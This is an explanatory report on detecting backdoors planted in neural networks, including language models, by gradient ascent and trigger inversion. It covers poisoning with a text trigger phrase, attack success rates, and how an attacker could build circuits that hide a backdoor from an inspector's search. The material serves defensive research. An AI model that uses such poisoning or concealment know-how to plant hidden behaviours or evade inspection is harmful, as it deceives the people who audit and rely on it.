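# Gradient ascent on inputs, embeddings and activations to detect hidden behaviours in neural networks

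## Background: logits, margins and hidden triggers

Gradient ascent on inputs is a way of examining a trained neural network by searching for inputs that make one of its outputs as large as possible. The searcher keeps the network fixed and changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that raises the chosen output. Researchers first used the method to picture what the units of an image network respond to. Security researchers have since used it to check networks, before they are put into use, for hidden behaviours that someone may have planted during training.

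### From an input to a score

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour). Each layer uses stored weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the result to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer computes for a given input are its activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits are raw scores with no fixed scale. They can be negative, and the logits for one input need not add up to any particular total.

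A function named softmax converts logits into probabilities. If $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$, then the probability of that class is

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{g_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}}.$$

Take a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and suppose that one review gets the logits 3 and 1. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 10 and 8 would give exactly the same probabilities, since only the difference between them counts. That difference is the margin. With more than two classes one has to say which rival to subtract, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, a method for detecting hidden triggers in image classifiers, subtract the strongest one:

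$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x).$$

The review in the example has a margin of 2 for "positive" and of −2 for "negative".

Some work on language models uses the difference between probabilities instead, which here would be 0.76. A logit margin of 10 already corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, so margins of 10 and 20 look almost the same in a search that measures probabilities. A class's probability can also rise merely because the logits of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) noted this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they used gradient ascent to draw images of a class as a classifier represents it. They wanted pictures of the class itself, so they maximised its raw logit. A margin also grows when the other logits fall, but this suits Wang and colleagues' method, because they expect a planted trigger to raise the logit of its own class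 and lower the others.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and first represents each token by a vector, the token embedding. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook account, these vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks of layers, and a final matrix followed by softmax then gives a probability for every token that might come next. The model can be used as a classifier by asking it a question and comparing only its scores for the permitted answers. A Stanford lecture (2025) gives the example of classifying the sentiment of a sentence about liking Jackie Chan. The prompt contains the sentence and stops just before naming its sentiment, and the answer is the word the model ranks as more likely to come next. For film reviews, one would compare the logits of the tokens "positive" and "negative".

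Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't be changed by a small amount, which causes considerable difficulty later. For example, no token lies a thousandth of the way from "good" to "great". But the embeddings of those two words are vectors of real numbers, and there are infinitely many points between them.

### Training and searching

Training and searching use the same calculus but hold different things fixed. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as running a batch of examples through the network, measuring how far the predictions are from the correct labels, and working backwards through the layers to find which weights to raise and which to lower. Training therefore changes the weights while keeping the examples fixed.

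In the search, Simonyan and colleagues kept the weights at the values that training had given them and worked backwards one step further, to the image. The gradient then shows how each pixel should change to raise the chosen logit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the same exchange for any unit in the network, with all parameters frozen. Because the weights never change, the search cannot add anything to the network. Whatever response it uncovers was there already, although it may be a response to an input that nobody would ever send. (The next section goes through the algorithm itself.)

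### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors are also often called Trojans. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise users would set it off by accident and become suspicious. Attackers had tampered with training data before, but NIST names BadNets, from 2017, as the first attack to plant a backdoor that way. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained model then classified any image with the patch as that class. Other image triggers include a faint pattern added to the whole picture and a second image blended into it.

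The example used from here on is a text classifier. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. The first copy was trained on ordinary reviews. For the second, 0.5% of the negative reviews had the phrase "Tell me seriously." inserted and were labelled positive. On unaltered test reviews, the first copy was right 92% of the time and the second 90.9%. When the phrase was added to negative test reviews, the second copy called every one positive.

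Here the target class, which the backdoor makes the model output, is "positive", and the source class, whose inputs the attacker wants misclassified, is "negative". The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters, in this case 0.5% of the negative reviews. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, is 100%. Only someone with both copies could tell that ordinary accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A buyer with only the second copy would see a model that is right about nine times in ten and would have no particular reason to complain.

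The attacker deliberately chose a bland phrase, "tell me seriously", which carries little sentiment and could appear in a review without drawing attention. A word like "magnificent" would have pushed any review towards "positive" even without a backdoor, and it would have looked odd in a complaint.

This kind of relabelling is called dirty-label poisoning. A person reading the training data could notice that hostile text is labelled "positive". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the phrase into positive reviews and keeps their correct labels. Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can contribute examples but can't control how others label them, and NIST regards it as the more realistic threat.

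Clean-label poisoning also requires altering more examples. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same phrase and the same small model on SST-2, a standard collection of labelled film-review sentences. Altering and mislabelling 0.5% of the negative examples gave an attack success rate of 100%, while the clean-label version reached 99.2% with 5% of the positive examples altered. The later experiments in *CSO-LLM* show how success grows with the amount of poisoned data. The figures below are for Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, on SST-2 with the trigger "Tell me seriously"; each is an average over ten models.

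| Training data | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | none | not applicable | 93.7% |
| Dirty-label | 1% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Dirty-label | 3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| Clean-label | 10% | 99.8% | 91.9% |

The gap between the two kinds of poisoning is probably to be expected. When a hostile review is labelled "positive", only the phrase accounts for the label, so training has to give it a lot of weight. The phrase adds little in a friendly review because the ordinary words already account for the label.

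Besides data poisoning, Wang and colleagues consider attackers who fully control the training process, and they note that an attacker can intercept a finished model and edit its weights directly. The person who receives the model cannot know which of these happened, if any did.

### What the inspector has to work with

Defenders can look for backdoors at several stages. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a training-time setting, in which the defender runs the training and can check the data for suspicious examples. Other defences monitor a model in use and try to catch triggered inputs as they arrive. The searches discussed here are a form of post-training detection, which takes place after training has finished and before anyone relies on the model.

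The inspector in this setting has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. According to Wang and colleagues, the inspector does not know whether there was an attack or what the trigger looks like, and cannot see the training data. The supplier may keep the data private, or the data may have been lost if the system is old, so the inspector has only the trained weights as evidence. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) gives the example of a government agency that buys a model without any right to its training data.

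The inspector also has no clean twin, meaning a model for the same task that is known to be free of backdoors. This restriction is realistic because, as Wang and colleagues and *CSO-LLM* point out, anyone who had such a model could use it and discard the suspect one. It still makes detection harder, because a twin would show how large a margin is normal for the task.

The inspector may have a few clean examples, collected independently. For the film reviews, *CSO-LLM* assumes a small set with correct labels. *MM-BD* needs no clean examples for detection. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) also uses no examples, and lets the inspector only feed numbers into the network's final part and read the logits. The inspector has no access to gradients, which rules out gradient ascent.

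*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines the inspector's task as determining whether a model has a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets. The inspector usually computes one number for each class, the detection statistic, and checks whether one class's value is far from the rest. The film-review model has only two classes, so each value can be compared with just one other, rather than the nine in a ten-class model, and the inspector has to use a fixed threshold instead. A more ambitious aim is trigger inversion, reconstructing the trigger or a working substitute from the model alone.

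### Hits and false alarms

A detector can miss a backdoored model or flag a clean one. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. ("Positive" here means "has a backdoor", not a positive review.) Google's glossary gives the example of a tumour classifier that catches 18 of 19 tumours and raises a false alarm on 6 of 458 healthy cases, so its true positive rate is about 95% and its false positive rate is 1.3%. Lowering the threshold for an alarm generally raises both rates, so either rate means little without the other.

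Test sets in backdoor detection are small because each test case is an entire trained model. *CSO-LLM* uses ten poisoned models and ten clean ones for each setting, so a single model changes the measured detection or false positive rate by ten percentage points. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 10% would raise no false alarms on ten clean models about one time in three. Both *CSO-LLM* and *MM-BD* score detections strictly, counting one as correct only if the detector also names the right target class.

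The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloadable models have one, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It will flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so an alarm would be correct about one time in twelve. That might be reason to examine the model more closely, but hardly enough to accuse its maker.

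### Does an unusually high output reveal a trigger?

The rest of this report depends on whether we can infer a planted trigger when a search drives one of a model's outputs unusually high.

Wang and colleagues give a decent reason to expect an abnormally strong response to a trigger. They argue that the network sees the same trigger in every poisoned example, whereas the natural signs of a class vary from one example to the next. But a search can also raise the output for a class through the class's intrinsic features, the ordinary features by which the model recognises it. On the film-review model, it can raise "positive" with words of praise and never find "Tell me seriously". Wang and colleagues concede that a clean model can also produce a similarly high output if its training data is badly unbalanced or if the members of a class all look much alike. NIST reports a more basic difficulty,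 identified by Khaddaj and colleagues. Without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Searches for an abnormally high output assume that the trigger is stronger than any natural feature, so they can only be as reliable as that assumption is for the model being tested.

A search can run on the input, the token embeddings or the activations of a hidden layer. An input search adjusts the pixels of an image or tries tokens one after another in a text. An embedding search adjusts the vectors that represent tokens, and may end at a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary. An activation search changes the hidden layer's activations directly, and may find activations that no input would produce.

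## How gradient ascent on an input works

Images are the simplest case, because their pixels can change by small amounts. Write $s(x)$ for the score that the searcher wants to raise and $x_t$ for the image after $t$ steps. Every step follows the same rule:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x s(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x s$ is the gradient, a list with one number per pixel giving the rate at which the score rises as that pixel brightens. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the image moves. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the limits the searcher has set.

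### The steps of the search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method, under the name activation maximization, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They started from an image of random pixels, each between 0 and 1. They used a forward pass, the ordinary calculation from input to output, to compute the activation of the chosen hidden unit, and a backward pass to compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. They moved the pixels a small step along the gradient, then rescaled the image so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average for the dataset. They repeated these steps until the activation had almost stopped rising. They ran this search from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation.

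The starting image, stopping rule and limit on the input can vary. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. Some researchers stop after a fixed number of steps. The limit can also be a range for each pixel, so that the projection clips values below black or above white. Erhan and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and got worse images. Someone inspecting a model for backdoors has more reason to accept this limit, because the images the model receives can't have pixels outside that range.

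### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose the input has only two numbers and the logit is $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, with weights $w = (3, 4)$. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The input must have length 1, and the search starts at (1, 0), where the logit is 3, with a step size of 0.1. The first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to length 1, giving about (0.96, 0.29) and a logit of 4.04. The next three steps give logits of 4.56, 4.80 and 4.91, and the search approaches (0.6, 0.8), where the logit is $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. No other input of length 1 gives a higher logit, because this one points in the same direction as the weights. Erhan and colleagues noted that the best input for a unit in a network's first layer is likewise a scaled copy of the unit's weights.

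Without the length limit, the logit has no maximum. The input (6, 8) gives a logit of 50, and (60, 80) gives 500. Many image networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so their logits can also keep rising along some directions as the input grows without limit. A maximum is therefore meaningful only relative to the limit on the input. If each number had to lie between 0 and 1 instead, the maximum logit would be 7, at (1, 1).

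A penalty can replace a hard limit. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit minus $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, a constant times the squared length of the image. In the two-number example, the best input is then $w/(2\lambda)$, and setting $\lambda = 2.5$ gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

Unlike the example, real networks have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one is uphill from its starting point. Erhan and colleagues expected this to cause trouble and were surprised when most of their nine starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their images were small, with digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of photographs of only 12 × 12. On patches of 20 × 20, the search no longer settled on a single best image. This is a serious problem for a detector that compares classes, since one class may score lower than another only because its search stopped on a lower peak. More restarts reduce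 the risk but take more computing time, and no number of them proves that the highest peak has been found.

### Which score to raise

The rule above works for any score with a gradient. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, lists the usual choices. Inside the network, the score can be the activation of a single unit, a channel (the same unit repeated at every position in the image) or an entire layer. At the output, it can be a class's logit or probability. People inspecting a model for backdoors mostly use output scores, because they don't know which hidden units a backdoor would use, but its effect has to appear in the model's output.

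A logit can rise without the class gaining anything on its rivals. Take the film review with logits of 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and suppose some change to the input adds 10 to both. A search on the "positive" logit records a gain of 10, although the model favours "positive" no more than before. The margin is unaffected, because the constant cancels:

$$\big(g_c + a\big) - \max_{k \neq c}\big(g_k + a\big) = g_c - \max_{k \neq c} g_k.$$

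A margin search follows the gradient of the chosen logit minus the gradient of its strongest rival. When another class becomes the strongest rival, the search starts pushing that one down instead. (Measured comparisons of the two scores in backdoor detection come later, with class subspace orthogonalization.)

Probabilities also ignore a constant added to every logit, but their gradient fades. With two classes, the probability $p$ depends only on the margin $m$, and its slope is

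$$\frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p).$$

At a margin of 2, the slope of the probability is about 0.105. It falls to 0.000045 at 10 and 0.000000002 at 20, so the search practically stops once the model is confident. The slope is also 0.000045 at a margin of −10, where the model firmly assigns the image to another class, so the search starts very slowly. Maximising the logarithm of the probability fixes only the slow start, because its slope, $1 - p$, is close to 1 when $p$ is small but still approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 1.

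Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising probabilities and found the images unimpressive. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits. One possible cause is the suppression of rival classes, and they suggested another, that softmax is hard to optimise through. They tried a reformulation meant to make this easier, but it did no better than raw probabilities, so the cause remained unclear.

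### From digits to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues trained their networks without labels and wanted to know what the hidden units responded to. They found that some third-layer units responded most strongly to shapes resembling digits. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each output corresponded to a named class, so they could generate a picture for any class they chose.

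The method became widely known in 2015 through DeepDream, which grew out of work at Google. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from an ordinary photograph and changed it to increase the activations of a whole layer, which strengthened whatever the layer already responded to in the image. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird looked more like one after each round, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky.

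Another of their examples is closer to the purpose of a backdoor search. When they generated pictures for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone holding it. Although nobody had planted this association in the training data, the search uncovered it using only the trained network, which is what a backdoor inspector hopes to do.

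### Making the images look natural

Plain gradient ascent on a modern image network doesn't usually produce a recognisable object. Olah and colleagues describe the typical result as an image full of noise, with meaningless fine patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They did not fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which searched for images matching a chosen direction in a network's activations, also reports fine-grained artefacts from the plain method.

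The remedy is a regulariser, an extra term or operation that favours natural-looking images. One kind penalises rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, commonly through total variation, the sum of the differences in brightness between all adjacent pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Another kind shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *SALVE* (2025) combines both kinds with a penalty on large pixel values to picture features extracted from a network's hidden layer. A third kind restricts the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

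Researchers can also change the path of the search without changing its objective. They adjust the strengths of the broad and fine wave patterns that make up the image, rather than adjusting individual pixels. The objective still has the same peaks, but the search tends to reach different ones.

Regularisers can hide the trigger that a search is meant to find. A plain white patch of 5 × 5 pixels on a black background has a total variation of 20, all of it along the edges. A black-and-white checkerboard of the same size, with white corners, has a total variation of 52, so a total-variation penalty counts more than twice as heavily against it. Small, high-contrast patches like this are a common choice of trigger. Random shifts would similarly work against a trigger that the network recognises only in one corner, and a generator trained on clean photographs may be unable to produce the trigger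 at all. But dropping the regularisers brings back the noise, so the searcher has to guess what kind of trigger to allow for when choosing them.

Even a well-regularised search tends to return a single example of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them. For one unit, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. A single search on a backdoored model's target class may likewise show only the class's ordinary features and miss the trigger.

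### How far the images can be trusted

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images show how a network processes natural ones. They compared activations at each layer of Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two natural photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity between natural photographs and images optimised for the same class was close to 0, so an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third of the layers, which are close to the score being maximised.

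They also showed that someone with access to a network can make the method produce almost any picture. In one construction, they added a small classifier that distinguished natural images from optimised ones with 99.49% accuracy. It let through the signal of a feather-detecting unit for natural images and that of a doughnut unit for optimised ones. The combined unit behaved like a feather detector in ordinary use, but gradient ascent on it produced a picture of a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Another construction replaced the classifier with extra units that stay inactive on natural images and switch on only at the much higher activations that optimised images cause. With this construction, all 512 units in one layer of a second network gave nearly identical pictures, and the network lost no accuracy.

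For backdoor detection, I would take these constructions more seriously than the similarity test.

A detector only compares how high the scores go, and an image containing a trigger does not have to resemble natural images inside the network either. However, an attacker who controls training could use a similar circuit to divert the search from a backdoor. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a startup hiding part of its model's behaviour from a regulator. They assume the regulator's method is fixed and known in advance, which would not be true of every inspector.

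The final argument from Geirhos and colleagues is mathematical. For example, a function of one number between 0 and 1 might have its minimum, 0, at the left end and its maximum, 1, at the right. In between, it could stay near 0 almost all the way across or jump almost at once to nearly 1. They proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes guarantees no better prediction elsewhere than guessing halfway between them. Exact prediction is possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input, but for almost nothing that resembles a network. A high peak therefore doesn't show how the model behaves on the inputs people will actually send. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using the images for exploration, alongside real examples.

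Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, do not respond to that critique, but they take one of its two proposed ways forward by abandoning maximisation. They adjust an image until the spread of activations in several layers matches that of real reference images. They also tested older methods by checking whether the network assigned each image to its intended class. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the standard method of ascent on wave patterns succeeded 21.3% of the time, against 99.9% for *VITAL*. In the other cases, another class had a higher logit than the target class, so the margin was negative. A method that imitates clean images is of doubtful use for finding triggers, though, because clean images don't contain any.

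### Detectors with a second classifier

Another network might be able to interpret the optimised images even if people can't do so reliably. Two detection methods use a second classifier, trained on many examples of backdoored and clean models, to tell the two apart. Their results are reported as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

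In *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), Kolouri, Saha and colleagues optimised up to ten images for testing any model for a given task. They fed the images to hundreds of clean and backdoored models, concatenated each model's logits, and trained a simple classifier on the results to tell the two kinds apart. They used gradients to adjust the images and the classifier together, keeping the models fixed. Checking a new model then takes only one forward pass per image. For traffic-sign models, the check took about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a method that tries to construct a trigger for every pair of classes.

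With triggers that had not appeared in the example models, the AUC was close to 1 for handwritten digits and for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It was 0.90 or 0.96 for traffic signs, depending on the type of network. Random images did much worse than the optimised patterns on everything except the digits. The patterns also worked on other network designs, with some loss of sensitivity. An attacker who had the patterns and the classifier could train a backdoored model to pass the test.

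In *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization*, Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2023) search each suspect model separately. Their detector, TRIGS, starts from random images and, for each class, runs 200 steps to raise the class's logit and another 200 to lower it. A ten-class model yields 20 images, and a second classifier examines these rather than the model's outputs. For models with many classes, TRIGS can instead summarise each pixel position across the images with statistics such as the mean and the median.

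The TRIGS researchers tested their method on the CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet models that Kolouri and colleagues had released, and on 1,200 vision transformers (a newer type of image network) that they had trained on ImageNet. They also reran the litmus patterns with the published code, but got much worse results than originally reported.

| AUC | CIFAR10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
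| Litmus patterns, reported by Kolouri and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Litmus patterns, rerun by Hussein and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| TRIGS, raising logits | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| TRIGS, lowering logits | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| TRIGS, both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| TRIGS, pixel statistics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Raising logits, the usual form of activation maximization, was only slightly better than guessing on CIFAR10. Lowering them worked far better, and the resulting images had visible traces of the trigger in their corners. Hussein and colleagues had reasoned that adding the trigger may be the easiest way to lower the logit of any class other than the target. This fits Wang and colleagues' expectation that a trigger suppresses the other classes, and it supports using margins, which reward a search for suppressing them.

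The main drawback of both detectors is that they need many example models. Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for most of their datasets. TRIGS used 1,000 or 2,000 examples in its main tests, though in a separate experiment 250 did nearly as well and 100 did noticeably worse. The inspector could train these examples on as little as 6% of the original amount of data, provided they had the same design as the suspect model. With a different design, the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9. Training 250 models to check one more is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models. The second classifier also learns from the kinds of attack in its examples, so it might miss a new kind.

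Maximum-margin detection, which Wang and colleagues published the year before TRIGS, compares the suspect model's own classes with each other instead of using a second classifier, so the inspector needs no example models. Class subspace orthogonalization builds on the same idea. Trigger inversion also examines one model at a time, but it searches for a single change that works on many images.

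## Reconstructing a trigger that works on many images

A tiny change is usually enough to make an image classifier misread one particular photograph, even if the classifier has no backdoor. In a clean network, a single change that makes the classifier label every car as a truck has to be large. If someone has planted a backdoor from cars to trucks, the trigger is a small change that does this. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) built a detector on this difference in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. The difference appears only when the same change is tested on several images, so trigger inversion needs at least a few clean images of each class.

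### A mask and a pattern for each class

Most later methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues. They describe a trigger by a pattern $p$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original image shows through, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. With a mask value of 0.75, a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a white pattern becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Attackers' masks normally contain only zeros and ones, but the search needs the values in between so that it can follow a gradient.

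For a candidate target class $t$, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_t(x_i') + \lambda \sum_j m_j,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of class $t$. Lowering the first term is the same as gradient ascent on the log-probability, averaged over $N$ clean images. The second term is a penalty on the total size of the mask. Without it, the search could simply paste a complete picture of the class over every image. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the final trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to class $t$.

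The inspector repeats the search for every class. The real trigger already makes the network predict the attacker's target class, so the smallest successful mask for that class should be no larger than the trigger. For any other class, the pattern has to outweigh the content of every image, which usually takes more pixels.

### Testing for an unusually small mask

Suppose the ten classes of a model give masks of size 14, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 67, 71 and 76. The median is 61. The distances from it, in the same order, are 47, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 6, 10 and 15, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 6. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 8.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The smallest mask is 47 below the median, so its anomaly index is 47/8.9, or 5.3. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and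 whose index is above 2.

The ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier inflates it. Here it is about 17, which would put the suspicious class only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean.

The test can't work on a model with two classes, because both mask sizes always get an index of 0.67. With more classes, the threshold of 2 is rather loose. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would fall beyond it on the small side, and the test would wrongly flag a clean ten-class model about one time in five.

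The original experiments covered six backdoored image classifiers. The researchers poisoned four of them with white squares at rates of 10–20%. The other two were face-recognition models that another team had infected by choosing a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retraining. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one and 23 others.

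The reconstructed triggers for the four poisoned models appeared in the same corner as the real ones. For traffic signs, the mask had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 pixels for the attacker's square. For the other two models, the search found masks of size 311 and 574, while the attackers' triggers covered about 3,500 pixels in different parts of the image. The reconstructions still worked, so a successful inversion yields a working substitute but may reveal little about the trigger the attacker used. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) suggests that gradient searches succeed partly because a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. A search can then get close to the trigger without matching it exactly.

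A reconstructed trigger that differs from the original can also be good enough to repair a model. Neural Cleanse stamped the reconstructed triggers on some clean images, kept the correct labels, and retrained each model briefly. The success rate of the original triggers fell from over 97% to at most 6.7%.

In their further tests on traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, detection stopped working once the square trigger grew beyond 14 × 14. In the worked example, a larger trigger that needed a mask of 50 instead of 14 would have an index of only 1.2. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoor, because small masks were no longer unusual. The searches still recovered the triggers, and only the outlier test failed.

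### The smallest addition that works

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's method, which later work calls PT-RED, adds a perturbation $v$ to each image instead of covering part of it. For each source class $s$ and target class $t$, it looks for the smallest $v$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f([x+v]_c)=t\big] \geq \pi.$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images of class $s$, $f$ gives the network's decision, and $[\cdot]_c$ clips pixels to their valid range. The left side is the share of images that the network classifies as $t$ when perturbed, and $\pi$ is 0.8 in the experiments.

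That share moves in jumps as images change class one by one, so it has no useful gradient. The search instead starts from $v = 0$ and uses gradient ascent to raise the average probability of $t$, stopping once 80% of the images have changed class. There is no size penalty, but stopping early keeps the perturbation small enough for comparison, though not necessarily as small as possible. The detection statistic is the perturbation's size, and a small value is suspicious.

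A ten-class model requires 90 searches, one for each ordered pair of classes. The inspector takes the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, so that small perturbations give large values, and fits a probability distribution to all but the nine largest values. The model counts as backdoored if the largest value would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The inspector can also correct for pairs of classes that the network already confuses, since the search from car to truck, for example, is easier if the network already classifies a few cars as trucks.

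Xiang and colleagues compared this with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR10, using 25 models for each row below. They planted the backdoors by adding 900 or 1,000 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones.

| Models judged correctly | PT-RED | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, one source class | 92% | 36% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, one source class | 92% | 16% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, nine source classes | 100% | 100% |
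| No backdoor | 100% | 84% |

Neural Cleanse detected every model with the faint pattern when all nine other classes were sources. Its misses on the same pattern with fewer source classes therefore came from its assumption that a trigger works on images of every class. The Neural Cleanse paper anticipated this problem and proposed searching each pair of classes separately, but the comparison used the standard version. The false alarm rate of 4 in 25 clean models is close to the one in five expected from a normal distribution.

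*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* notes that PT-RED can search for a perturbation to a hidden layer's activations instead of to the pixels.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) had already started from the hidden layers. The method runs a clean image through the network, picks one hidden neuron and tries different activations for it, while holding the rest of its layer at the values the image produced. The later layers then compute the logits as usual. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and raising it to about 70 sharply increases the logit for "car".

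A neuron becomes a candidate if it consistently affects one class more than the others. The program records the neuron's weakest effect on each class across all the clean images, then subtracts the second-highest of these values from the highest. This filters out neurons that affect only some images and neurons that represent a feature two classes share.

Perhaps no image can produce an activation of 70, so the next step is a gradient search for a mask and pattern that excite the candidate neuron without changing the others in its layer. This usually fails in a clean network, because ordinary neurons respond to overlapping features and are hard to change separately. If the search finds a pattern, the inspector stamps it on images that were not used in the search and counts how many the network assigns to the suspected class.

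The tests covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one clean image per class. Most of the backdoored models had poisoning rates of 1%, 9% or 50%. The reconstructed patterns redirected all the held-back images in most backdoored models, and at least 77% in the rest. But the patterns for a few clean CIFAR10 models redirected as many as 80%. Some of those patterns looked like antlers and made the models classify other images as deer. Most deer in the training set have antlers, so the search had found an intrinsic feature that was nearly as effective as a trigger.

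Neural Cleanse had the same trouble in their tests. On a model with a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane", it recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a shape resembling a wing in the other 40%, depending on the random start. On one type of CIFAR10 network, it detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger. The Neural Cleanse researchers had detected triggers covering 18% of the image on handwritten digits and 39% on faces. They expected larger triggers to be detectable in models with more classes, but digits and CIFAR10 both have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain the whole difference.

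The published comparison between the two methods also makes ABS look better than it should. It reports the share of models detected for Neural Cleanse, but the average success of the reconstructed patterns for ABS.

ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to set off the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by training models to spread the backdoor over several neurons. They still detected all of these models, but had to examine the top 40 candidates instead of the top 10. They acknowledged that a better-designed attack might need several neurons acting together, and searching every combination would take far too long.

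### When the trigger has another form

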